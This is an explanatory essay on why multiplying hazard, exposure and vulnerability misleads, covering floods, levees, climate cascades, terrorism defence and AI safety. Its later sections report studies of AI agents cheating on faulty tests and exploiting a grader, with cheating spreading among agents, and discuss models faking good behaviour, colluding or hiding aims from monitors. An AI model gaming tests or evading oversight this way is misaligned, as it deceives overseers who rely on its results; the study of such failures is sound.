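Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, examined a framework that the US Department of Homeland Security used to protect important assets, and the formula behind it. Cox objected that the formula does not adjust for correlations among its terms. Cox also argued that the resulting risks cannot simply be added together, that the scores do not show how best to divide a defence budget, and that the numbers for threat, vulnerability and consequence are subjective and ambiguous.

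Two years later the National Academies committee similarly wrote that in terrorism, "independence of threats, vulnerabilities, and consequences does not typically hold". Because of this and feedback, it rejected multiplying the three terms to calculate terrorism risk. It still called the looser idea that risk is some function of the three "philosophically suitable" for breaking risk into parts.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the use of probabilities. They were answering an earlier Academies committee, which had advised the department to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries instead of feeding in estimated attack probabilities. They write the formula as

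Risk = P(A) × P(S | A) × C

where A is an attack, S is its success and C is the loss from a successful attack. They call the expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator" of terrorism risk, which officials can use to judge the benefit of a policy.

This version addresses part of Cox's objection because it makes vulnerability conditional on an attack. A correctly estimated P(S | A) already reflects any tendency for attacks to come when defences are weak. C likewise accounts for such dependence if it is the average loss over successful attacks.

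These numbers are much harder to estimate than to multiply. Ezell and colleagues agree that the probability of attack is the hardest to estimate, and suggest asking experts to compare attacks by technical difficulty instead of guessing absolute probabilities. They also argue that avoiding numbers is risky. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, of the board that produced the estimate, had meant a 65% chance, but readers at the State Department thought the phrase meant a much lower one. When Kent asked the colleagues who had all agreed on the phrase what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from a 20% chance to an 80% chance.

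Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply that the words "given that it occurs" hide the most important question, which is why the attacker decided to strike. They consider an attacker who waits until the chance of success is high enough. For example, suppose that an attack on a building would succeed 10% of the time on nine days out of ten, and 90% of the time on the tenth day, when the guard is away. An attacker who picks a day at random succeeds 18% of the time. One who waits for the guard to leave succeeds 90% of the time. Both figures are correct values of P(S | A), and an analyst who has studied only the building cannot know which to use. (Attackers who change their plans in response to new defences raise the further problem of feedback, which the next section covers.)

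Brown and Cox's second article, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), answers the complaint that they rely on toy examples. They argue that one small case where correlation reverses the ranking is enough to refute the claim that a formula is a useful guide to priorities in general. The two farms are such a case. But a counterexample cannot show how often rankings are reversed among real targets, or by how much, and a formula that sometimes misranks targets could still be better than what a department would use instead. Brown and Cox don't think this formula is better, and they say nobody has shown that it does better than chance.

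The two sides disagree about whether intelligence analysts can supply the conditional numbers the formula needs, though both could accept its mathematics. The Federal Emergency Management Agency also seems to have had doubts, since it cut the weight of threat in some of its grant calculations from 0.20 to 0.10 to make the rankings less dependent on assumptions about threat.

### Adding hazards together

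Correlation also matters when an analyst adds the risks from separate hazards. Suppose each year a town has a 10% chance of a flood and a 10% chance of a long power cut. Either one alone costs $10 million, but both together cost $100 million because the pumps that would drain the flood need electricity.

Adding the two risks gives (0.1 × $10 million) + (0.1 × $10 million) = $2 million a year. If the hazards are independent, there is an 18% chance of exactly one and a 1% chance of both, so the true expected loss is (0.18 × $10 million) + (0.01 × $100 million) = $2.8 million. If every flood knocks out the power and there are no other power cuts, the expected loss is 0.1 × $100 million = $10 million.

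A single expression covers all these cases. If q is the chance that both happen in the same year, then in millions of dollars:

Expected loss = 2 + 80q

The 80 is the extra cost when the hazards coincide, 100 − (10 + 10). The simple sum is therefore right if the hazards never coincide or if coinciding adds no extra cost, but independence guarantees neither condition. Hendrycks's textbook equation adds up the risk from "each independent hazard", but in the $2.8 million case the hazards are independent and the sum of their separate risks is still too low.

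The extra cost can also be negative. If the flood and the power cut would each close the same factory for the same month, having both might cost $10 million, the same as having one. The expected loss would then fall to $1 million if the two events always happened together.

Expected losses still add up without independence, as the previous section explained, provided each estimate allows for the other hazard. The $10 million estimate does not, because it is the cost of a flood when the power stays on. If the hazards were independent, the analyst could assign half of the $100 million joint loss to each. Each hazard would then cost 0.9 × $10 million + 0.1 × $50 million = $14 million on average when it happens, and adding the two risks would give the correct $2.8 million.

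Even when costs simply add, so that both hazards together cost $20 million, the most expensive years are more frequent if the hazards tend to occur together. The average cost is $2 million a year whether or not the hazards are linked. But a town with $15 million in reserve would run out of money about once in 100 years if the hazards were independent, and about once in 10 if they always occurred together.

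### Compound and cascading risks

Climate researchers have many examples of this, and have had trouble agreeing on what to call them. Simpson, Mach and colleagues (2021), in *A framework for complex climate change risk assessment*, found at least a dozen terms for complicated risks in recent reports by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, beyond the two in its glossaries. They propose three kinds of combination:

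- **Aggregate:** independent causes add to a risk, as when someone who works outdoors also happens to live in the tropics.
- **Compound:** causes or risks interact, in one direction or both, as when heat and drought make each other's effects worse.
- **Cascading:** one event triggers others. Drought kills trees, the dead trees feed wildfires, and the burnt slopes then slide.

Simpson and colleagues add a fourth element, people's responses to climate change, to hazard, exposure and vulnerability. They describe three levels of complexity for risk assessments. The simplest considers one cause for each element, such as heat for hazard and income for vulnerability. The next allows several causes to interact within and between elements, and the most complex also includes interactions among different risks. They warn that assessing each risk on its own can underestimate both the individual risks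 and the total.

The European heatwave of 2018 had most of these features. Railway lines buckled in the heat. Drought lowered the rivers, which restricted shipping and left some nuclear power stations without enough cooling water. Heat, drought and strong winds produced wildfires that killed more than 100 people in the Attica region of Greece. An analyst who assumed that barges could take over from rail freight would have underestimated the risk, because the same weather restricted both.

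Correlation helped in one respect, because dry weather in northern Europe tends to go with wet weather in the south. Crop yields fell by as much as half in parts of central and northern Europe, but southern Europe had more rain than usual and good growing conditions, and its harvest prevented larger price rises. Adding up the worst plausible harvest in every region would have overstated the danger to Europe's food supply, just as multiplying averages overstates the loss on a farm whose crop ripens in the calm season.

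Poverty can link exposure and vulnerability in the same way. Simpson and colleagues note that low-paid workers often have outdoor jobs and badly ventilated homes, and lose relatively more from a missed day of work. A city that multiplied its average exposure to heat by its average vulnerability would miss that many of the most exposed people are also the most vulnerable.

A single chain of events can raise several factors. As fish catches decline in the open Caribbean, small-scale fishers move to shallow water, where they sometimes use methods that damage coral reefs. Reefs absorb an average of 97% of wave energy, so their loss leaves the coast more exposed to hurricanes. The fishers also sell what they own to make up for the poor catches, which leaves them less able to rebuild.

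The framework is mainly useful as a checklist of connections to look for before multiplying or adding terms. It does not give a formula for how much these interactions add to the risk.

A group of legal scholars and computer scientists has adapted it to the European Union's AI Act, which classifies many systems as high-risk according to their intended use. Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, argue that this can make the rules too strict or too lenient, because the danger depends on how several factors combine in a particular setting. One of their examples is a system that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend:

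| Element | In the reoffending example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | An opaque model; training data that are poor or misused |
| Exposure | Legal principles at stake, such as equality and the right to a defence |
| Vulnerability | Ethnicity, economic conditions and education of the people affected |
| Response | Safeguards in how the system is governed and used |

The hazards can compound. For example, poor data may produce a biased prediction, and an opaque model makes the bias harder for a defendant to challenge. The method estimates the likelihood of harm from the hazards and safeguards, and its severity from the hazards, exposure and vulnerability. Because hazards influence both, likelihood and severity will often be high together. This would be a problem if a regulator multiplied their average scores, but Ferrigno and colleagues propose making a qualitative judgement and then weighing benefits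 against harms. They have not yet shown that different regulators using the method would reach the same answer.

### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, increasingly work in teams. If agents misbehaved independently, a developer could test one and multiply its rate of misbehaviour by the number deployed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether one agent's cheating makes others cheat, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and six leading models. Vaid wrote down the design and predictions of each experiment before running it.

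Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which had the wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises a test and returns its expected answer. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail the test, or stop and report the fault. An agent counted as cheating if it used a forbidden trick to pass.

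Agents in teams could also open a shared record of what their teammates had submitted. An automatic check labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one, and "rejected" otherwise. The results below are for the model that Vaid used in most of the experiments, gpt-5.6-luna:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the problem, working alone | 7% |
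| An empty team record, and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

The 94% comes from teams in which the cheats arose naturally. Among teammates who saw only honest work, 4% cheated. Part of that difference could be due to the problems, since some are probably easier to cheat on, which would make an agent and its teammates all more likely to cheat. Vaid controlled for this by planting records and using the same problems in every condition. Adding one accepted cheat to the record then raised cheating from 44% to 96%, which is a smaller effect than the natural comparison suggests but still very large.

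Other models differed. With one accepted cheat in the record, gpt-4.1 cheated 86% of the time instead of 9%, and gpt-5.6-terra 58% instead of 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This ranking of the models may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

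Agents seem to treat the acceptance partly as permission. Single agents that saw the statement about acceptance but no cheat cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for agents with an empty record and no such statement. But the record also contains working code, which may be why many agents copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a second problem in the same conversation (70% compared with 32%). Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

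Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours but no labels. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. When the honest agents kept quiet, the share of the other 191 agents that cheated on the first problem reached 30% after three further rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, it reached 12%. A developer who had tested agents alone and found 7% cheating would expect about 13 of the 191 to cheat, whereas a rate of 30% means about 57.

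Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Copying does not explain all of this difference. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none cheated when the record was empty, so shared frustration can also lead neighbours to cheat. On the second problem given to the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread of cheating evidently depends a great deal on the task. Every task in the study was a programming problem with one faulty test.

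Dependence has its largest effect on the chance that everyone fails at once. Suppose four agents work in turn and each has a 7% chance of cheating. If they are independent, the chance that all four cheat is 0.07⁴, or about 1 in 42,000. If the first has a 7% chance and each of the others has a 94% chance after seeing a cheat accepted, the chance that all four cheat is 0.07 × 0.94³, or about 1 in 17. A developer who relied on the agents to check one another's work would be assuming that the first figure applies.

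Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but cheating has also spread after an agent found a cheat on its own. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on 71 open mathematical problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one agent discovered a flaw in the automatic grader. Over the next 27 minutes, the trick for exploiting the flaw spread through a shared library, and the agents used it to get the remaining 34 problems marked as solved. This was one run with no comparison group, but the trick's spread through the library is good evidence that agents learned it from one another.

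The cause is less clear in some incidents outside experiments. In one 2026 case, agents used a message board to exchange ways to exploit a task. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may therefore have attracted agents that would have misbehaved anyway, as well as influencing them. Both explanations make failures correlated, but they call for different remedies. Closing the board would stop agents from influencing one another but would do little about a tendency they all acquired in training.

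### Alignment methods that fail under the same conditions

Safeguard failures can be correlated too. Many AI developers rely on defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one can work when another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate how much this depends on the safeguards failing independently. A single safeguard that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% chance of disaster. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time leave a 1 in 10 billion chance if their failures are independent. If they all fail in exactly the same circumstances, the chance is 10%, ten times higher than with the single safeguard.

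Safeguards probably fail neither entirely independently nor always together, and even a small chance of joint failure can account for most of the risk. If a system has ten safeguards and there is a 1% chance of a common cause, a condition that defeats all of them at once, the chance of disaster is at least 1%, however well the safeguards work otherwise.

Dung and Mai looked for such conditions among seven methods of making AI systems share human goals. Five of the methods work roughly as follows:

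- **Human feedback** trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- **AI feedback** replaces some or all of those ratings with ones from another AI, which applies written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training** uses a less capable supervisor to train a more capable model.
- **Debate** has two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- **Representation engineering** finds patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them.

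They then asked whether each method would have a non-negligible chance of failing under seven conditions:

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling to pay for safety | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
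| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lessons from training carry over dangerously | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

By these judgements, every condition that threatens human feedback also threatens AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, so using all three together would give much less protection than one would expect from three methods. Debate and representation engineering share only the last condition, so Dung and Mai think combining them could be especially valuable, if debate works in practice and the two are compatible.

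They also argue that researchers should often prefer a method that fails for different reasons over a more reliable one that fails for the same reasons. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. Adding a second that independently fails 10% of the time brings the chance that both fail down to 1%. Adding one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the existing one also fails, brings that chance down only to 5%.

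The other two methods are Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals, and iterated amplification, in which a person divides hard tasks among AI helpers and a stronger AI learns from the result. Both score well except on cost. The score for iterated amplification is doubtful because Dung and Mai mark it as not prone to faked good behaviour or collusion in their summary table, but say in their discussion that it may be prone to both.

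The whole analysis rests on their reading of the literature, and they describe it as highly exploratory. A "yes" in the table can mean anything from a modest chance of failure to near certainty, and the seven conditions are not equally likely. Two methods that are both open to collusion might also fail in different cases of collusion. The table shows where failures could be correlated, but a covariance cannot be calculated from it.

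Dung and Mai leave monitoring out of their comparison, but models that fake good behaviour could undermine it too. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat alignment research as reducing the hazard and monitoring as reducing exposure. A model that had learned to hide its aims would be more dangerous and harder to catch, so hazard and exposure would be high together, as they are on the farm whose crop ripens in the stormy season.

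## When reducing one factor changes another

Correlations describe how hazard, exposure and vulnerability vary together while people keep behaving as they did before. But planners use the risk equation to decide what to change, and changing one factor can change another, as when the lobby manager's new mat attracted more visitors.

Towns often grow beside rivers, where the land is flat and boats can carry goods, so the places with the most floods may also have the most people. Someone who relied on that correlation would expect fewer people to live there after a levee reduced flooding. But a levee makes the land more attractive, and more people may move in. With more data, planners could measure the correlation more precisely, but they still wouldn't know what effect the levee would have.

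### How much of the benefit remains

Let exposure E and vulnerability V depend on hazard H:

R = H × E(H) × V(H)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to ln H gives the proportional change in risk for each proportional change in hazard:

d ln R / d ln H = 1 + d ln E / d ln H + d ln V / d ln H

The 1 is the direct effect, the only one that the simple product includes. The second term is roughly the percentage by which exposure changes when somebody raises the hazard by 1%, and the third is the same for vulnerability. Both are zero if nobody responds. The second is negative if people expose themselves more as the hazard falls, and the third is negative if they protect themselves less.

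Here are three cases in which only exposure responds:

| Rise in exposure for each 1% cut in hazard | Value of the formula | Effect of a 1% cut on risk | Effect of halving the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Falls 1% | Falls 50% |
| 0.6% | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | Falls 0.4% | Falls 24% |
| 1.3% | 1 − 1.3 = −0.3 | Rises 0.3% | Rises 23% |

The last column assumes that, as the hazard falls further, people keep responding at the same rate. The lobby is close to the middle row because the mat halved the rate of falls but cut the expected loss by only 25%.

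A 1% cut in hazard increases risk only if the resulting increases in exposure and vulnerability add up to more than 1%. Two modest increases can be enough. For example, if exposure rises by 0.6% and vulnerability by 0.5%, the formula gives −0.1, and risk rises slightly. The result can also change over time, because a suburb behind a new levee takes time to build.

### Building behind levees

When a levee keeps out ordinary floods, people build on the land behind it, so a flood high enough to overtop it does more damage than it would have before. Flood researchers call this the levee effect. It is a case of risk compensation, in which people take more risks because something has made an activity safer.

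*The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* (Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues, 2020) describes how new levees in 1964 encouraged many people to settle in Char Jabbar, a village in Bangladesh. In November 1970 a cyclone sent water over the levees, and about 6,000 people died. The case shows how flood protection can increase exposure, but not by how much, because the settlers might have been no safer in another village on the same coast.

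The law can contribute to increased exposure behind a levee. In *Unnatural Disaster*, an article on the Mississippi floods, Larry Buss of the US Army Corps of Engineers explains that once a levee meets the standards of the national flood insurance programme, floodplain rules no longer apply to the land behind it. Developers can then build there as if it were not on a flood plain.

In US cities, Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, compared changes in house building where new levees went up with changes in areas that had none. They found that the levees raised the rate of building by more than 50%. The effect faded but lasted for decades.

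Raising the rate of building by 50% raises exposure by less than 50%, because many houses are already there. Suppose the number of houses on a flood plain was growing by 2% a year and a levee raises that to 3%. After 20 years there are about 22% more houses than there would be without the levee. If the levee halved the chance of a flood, the expected loss is still 39% lower. This corresponds to a rise in exposure of about 0.3% for each 1% cut in hazard. If a levee cut the chance of a flood by 90%, there would have to be ten times as many houses to cancel the reduction in expected loss. Georgic and Klaiber likewise write that extra building may "partially" offset the benefit of levees.

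The response also varies widely between places. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, published by Springer Nature Communities, matches thousands of US levees with about 70 years of land-use records. After a levee went up, urban growth accelerated more on the protected flood plain than in the surrounding county. But in some counties growth slowed after levees arrived, and the researchers think regulation may have gradually reversed the overall effect. They also point out that urban growth is not the same as risk.

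Ouazad and Kahn (2025), in *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, examined the levees built after the US Flood Control Act of 1936. House prices rose in protected areas relative to nearby unprotected land, but population density rose or fell depending on the statistical specification. They also simulated how people respond to a government's future plans. If residents expect the government to protect any land where enough people live, they have a reason to build on the flood plain, which then gives the government a reason to add levees. In the simulations, three to four times as many people moved into the flood plain when planners could not commit to a long-term plan. Exposure and protection therefore increase each other, and an analyst who looks only at how levees affect building will miss the effect of building on later levee construction.

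Mapping a floodplain boundary may also affect where people build. *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* reports that 24% of the country's developed land lies within 250 metres of the edge of the official 100-year floodplain, where floods still happen but regulation is lighter. This is weaker evidence of feedback, since people might have settled near rivers anyway.

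Levees can also make people less prepared. Vinnakota and Ziff (2023), in *Levees*, found that the number of households with flood insurance fell by 20% after levee construction. Insurance becomes cheaper, and the rules about who must buy it looser, only if the US emergency management agency later accredits the levee, and accreditation had no further effect on the number of insured households. Households therefore seem to have responded to the levee itself. Insurance does not affect how much physical damage a flood does to a house, so vulnerability in UNDRO's sense stays the same, but uninsured owners will find it harder to rebuild.

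Ferdous and colleagues looked for changes in both exposure and vulnerability along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, which has a levee on only one bank. Over about 30 years, population density grew by 22 people per square kilometre a year in a protected district and by 10 in an unprotected one across the river. Then came the flood of 2017, when the river reached a record height:

| Area | Deaths per 100,000 people |
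|---|---|
| Rural, protected | 3 |
| Rural, unprotected | 1 |
| Town with stronger levees | 2 |
| Town with weaker levees | 1 |

The flood covered a similar share of the land in protected and unprotected areas (59% and 55%), so Ferdous and colleagues suggest that the death rate was higher behind levees because people there had become complacent. But the rates imply only about three deaths among the roughly 111,000 people in the protected rural area, and one or two among the roughly 146,000 in the unprotected one. Ferdous and colleagues also urge caution because the areas differed in other ways, such as literacy.

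The death rates also leave out the ordinary floods that the levees prevented. The protected areas had less damage from year to year and more economic growth. In the protected rural area, 42% of people had electricity, compared with 21% in the unprotected one. Since richer countries tend to lose fewer people in floods of a given size, protection could eventually reduce vulnerability through higher incomes. The third term in the formula would then be positive, and the levee would reduce risk by more than the simple product suggests.

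### Learning from the last disaster

People who have been through a flood often prepare better for the next one. *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* (Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues, 2022) compared 26 pairs of floods and 19 pairs of droughts. The events in each pair struck the same area, on average 16 years apart. The paper scored the change in hazard, exposure, vulnerability and impact from the first event to the second, on a scale from −2 (large decrease) to +2 (large increase). Vulnerability had fallen by the second event in 80% of the pairs.

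Four of the flood pairs show how much the results varied:

| Place | Change in hazard | First flood | Second flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danube, 2002 and 2013 | Peak flow up 31% | €4 billion | €2.32 billion |
| Barcelona, 1995 and 2018 | Average rainfall up from 38 mm to 45 mm | €33.6 million | €3.5 million |
| Piura, Peru, 1998 and 2017 | Peak flow down 18% | 366 deaths | 159 deaths |
| Malmö, Sweden, a few years before 2014 and 2014 | From a once-in-24-years storm to a once-in-135-years storm | €6 million | €66 million |

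The Danube and Barcelona were the only places in the study where a more severe event did less harm. Germany and Austria had spent about €3.6 billion between the floods on defences, warnings and stricter building codes. Barcelona had spent about €136 million on structural works and improved its forecasts. The Danube is the more convincing case, because Barcelona's second storm lasted 21 hours instead of four, and drains usually handle slow rain better. In Piura, new forecasts and evacuation drills probably helped reduce deaths even though more people lived in the path of the flood.

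Preparation was less effective against events much worse than the one before. In almost all of the seven pairs like this, the second event did more harm. Kreibich and colleagues attribute this partly to structures that work only up to a limit. Malmö's sewers, for example, could not carry the water from the 2014 storm, and basements flooded across the city.

The 80% figure does not prove that the first disaster caused the improvement. Vulnerability to floods and droughts was falling worldwide during the same decades, so some of these places would have become safer anyway. The same experts scored both the causes and the impacts, and knowing that damage had fallen may have influenced their view of vulnerability. For floods, changes in hazard and exposure were correlated (r = 0.55), probably because larger floods cover more land, which raises exposure even if people live in the same places.

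If disasters do teach people to prepare, vulnerability falls as the hazard rises, and the third term of the formula is negative. When climate change makes floods worse, better preparation then offsets some of the added danger. But when a planner reduces the hazard, the same relationship means that vulnerability rises. A levee that stops small floods also prevents people from learning from them, and Ferdous and colleagues cite research showing that communities adapt less where structural protection is very strong.

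### Attackers who learn before they choose

Terrorists may be able to study the defender's risk analysis as well as the target. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they would probably fail. The attacker picks the third. Because of the ranking, the two attacks that the experts thought most likely now have no chance of happening.

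Keeping the analysis secret would prevent this, but an attacker may still learn things the defender does not know. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker can carry out either attack A on one port city or attack B on another. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and a successful attack on an undefended city kills 1 million people. The defender can protect one city heavily, which reduces the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which reduces the deaths from a successful attack on either to 200,000.

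A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, so it recommends defending only against B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker goes ahead with it. Otherwise the attacker tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time. The expected number of lives saved is:

- **Defending only against B:** 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
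- **Splitting the defence:** (0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000

The best choice depends on what the attacker can learn. The table adds two other cases, using the attack probabilities that Brown and Cox give for them:

| What the attacker can find out | Expected deaths with no defence | Saved by defending only against B | Saved by splitting the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 600,000 | 540,000 | 480,000 |
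| Whether B would work | 720,000 | 540,000 | 576,000 |
| Whether each attack would work | 720,000 | 378,000 | 576,000 |

Defending only against B is correct in the first row, where the attacker always chooses B. It is also correct if research would change the odds only a little, for example by showing that B's chance of success is 40% or 80% instead of 60%, because B would still be the better bet. A defender who does not know which row applies can compare the worst cases. Splitting the defence leaves at most 144,000 expected deaths, while defending only against B could leave 342,000. Brown and Cox recommend this kind of cautious choice when the attacker's information is unknown. (Models with separate decisions for attacker and defender, which a later section covers, develop the idea further.)

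Expected deaths without a defence are higher in the last row than when the attacker can learn nothing. Brown and Cox call this row the lowest risk to the defender, because the attacker gives up if neither plan would work. That lowers the chance of an attack from 100% to 72%, but every attack that goes ahead now succeeds.

In all three rows the attacker cares only about success, and the defences affect only the number of deaths, so the attacker never reacts to them. A further example from Brown and Cox deals with attackers who do react. It uses invented records of past attacks, which the defender sees only as totals:

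| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Total | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups of attackers succeed more often with B than with A. In the totals, though, A looks about four times as likely to succeed as B, only because the elite attackers nearly always used it. The defender relies on the totals and strengthens the defences against A. If this pushes everyone towards B and the success rates in each group stay the same, the overall success rate rises from 29% to 49%. The defender's figures for threat and vulnerability were accurate, but they described the attackers' past choices, so the defender could not use them to predict the effect of changing the defences.

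The example is somewhat contrived. The 91% comes from only 11 attacks, and the elite attackers must have had some reason, such as cost, for rarely using the method that worked best for them. If that reason still applied, they might give up instead of switching.

### Whether people give safer AI systems more to do

A safer AI system could prompt the same kind of response as a levee. A company might release it to more people or connect it to more sensitive data, and users might check its work less often. Theorists have modelled part of this process, and data from 2026 give some idea of how users behave.

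*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) models companies competing to build a powerful technology. Each company can accept more risk of disaster in return for a more capable product. A safety breakthrough lets a company offer the same performance at lower risk or higher performance at the same risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains that competition can lead companies to use the whole safety gain for performance. In the feedback formula, the response would then be 1% for each 1% of added safety, leaving no safety benefit.

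The safety gain remains if companies are already near the limit of what they can build, because they cannot easily turn extra safety into extra performance. Oddly, the model implies that a small safety improvement may do the most good at the least careful companies, because they are more likely to be near that limit. A breakthrough can even increase total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers this "highly unlikely to apply in practice". A full offset is possible in the model, but the model cannot be used to estimate the offset among real companies because its results depend on assumptions about their motives and costs.

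Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports field data on Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, users of the version studied had to approve each action, but they could let the agent proceed without asking. People who had used it fewer than 50 times chose full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the figure was over 40%. The longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

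Experienced users still paid attention to the agent, interrupting it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start, while others may have stopped using it. None of these figures isolates the effect of safety. Users may have given the agent more freedom because it was useful or because they had learned how to change the settings.

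A later change to the same product is closer to a test of feedback, because a new safeguard came first and more autonomy followed. In August 2026 the company replaced manual approval with an automated safety check as the default for many users. The check lets most actions proceed and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) lists longer autonomous work and better safety among the reasons for the change. In October the company announced it would extend the check to most of its other Claude apps.

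The available figures suggest that this extra autonomy offsets only a small part of the safety gain. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89%. Because the share missed fell from about 86% to 11%, the agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands to cancel the benefit. Among business customers, users of the new mode produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes) than others.

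This comparison is rough because the company tested its own product and the busiest programmers may have adopted the new mode first. An agent that works unattended for hours may also take on riskier tasks, which a count of code changes would not measure. Anthropic reports that serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of the automated sessions that its safety systems had flagged, compared with 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval. But these percentages do not measure how often each kind of session was flagged or the total harm.

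Safety work can also slow or narrow deployment. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and Anthropic trains it to ask when a task is ambiguous. The automated check returns control to the user after repeated blocks, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Before the new default, about a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off, so the change meant more supervision for some users. When a safeguard reduces exposure as well as the hazard, the second term in the formula is positive and the risk falls by more than the simple product would predict.

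Competition could weaken this effect too. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who divide their spending between safety, which determines the chance of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well they compete. Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, uses "safety tax" to mean the performance a developer gives up by spending on safety. A developer that gives up performance may attract fewer users and so reduce exposure to its own system. But if those users switch to a less careful rival, the total risk could still rise.

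## Whether reducing one factor to zero removes the risk

A rise in exposure can cancel the benefit of halving a hazard, but not of eliminating it. If a river can no longer flood, nobody suffers flood damage, however many people move to its banks. Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* gives the general rule that the risk from a hazard is zero if any one factor is zero. A shark, for example, is a hazard but poses no risk if nobody goes into the water.

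### Why the rule is valid

The rule follows from the exact product for a single hazard h:

Expected loss from h = P(h) × P(contact | h) × E[loss | h and contact]

If any factor in the product is zero and the others are finite, the expected loss is zero. This assumes that the hazard does no harm without contact. Since losses can't be negative, an expected loss of zero also means that there is no chance of a loss, even a rare one.

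Reducing exposure to zero removes the risk even if exposure and hazard are correlated. Exposure can't be negative, so if its average is exactly zero, it is zero every day, whatever the hazard. If the average is very low but not zero, correlation can make the risk much larger than the product of the averages. Suppose a vault is open one day a year, and a thief who knows this comes on that day. Average exposure is only 1/365, but the thief is certain to find the vault open, so multiplying the averages would understate the risk by a factor of 365.

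A planner can rely on this rule only if the factor is actually zero for every way the hazard can cause harm, and stays zero. Even then, the zero removes only the risk from that hazard, and other hazards still contribute to the total.

### When the zero is only an estimate

Suppose engineers are 95% confident that a dangerous system is completely isolated, which would make exposure zero. If they are wrong, exposure is 0.2. Expected exposure is then:

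(0.95 × 0) + (0.05 × 0.2) = 0.01

If the hazard has a probability of 0.1, vulnerability is 0.5 and one million units are at stake, the expected loss is:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500 units

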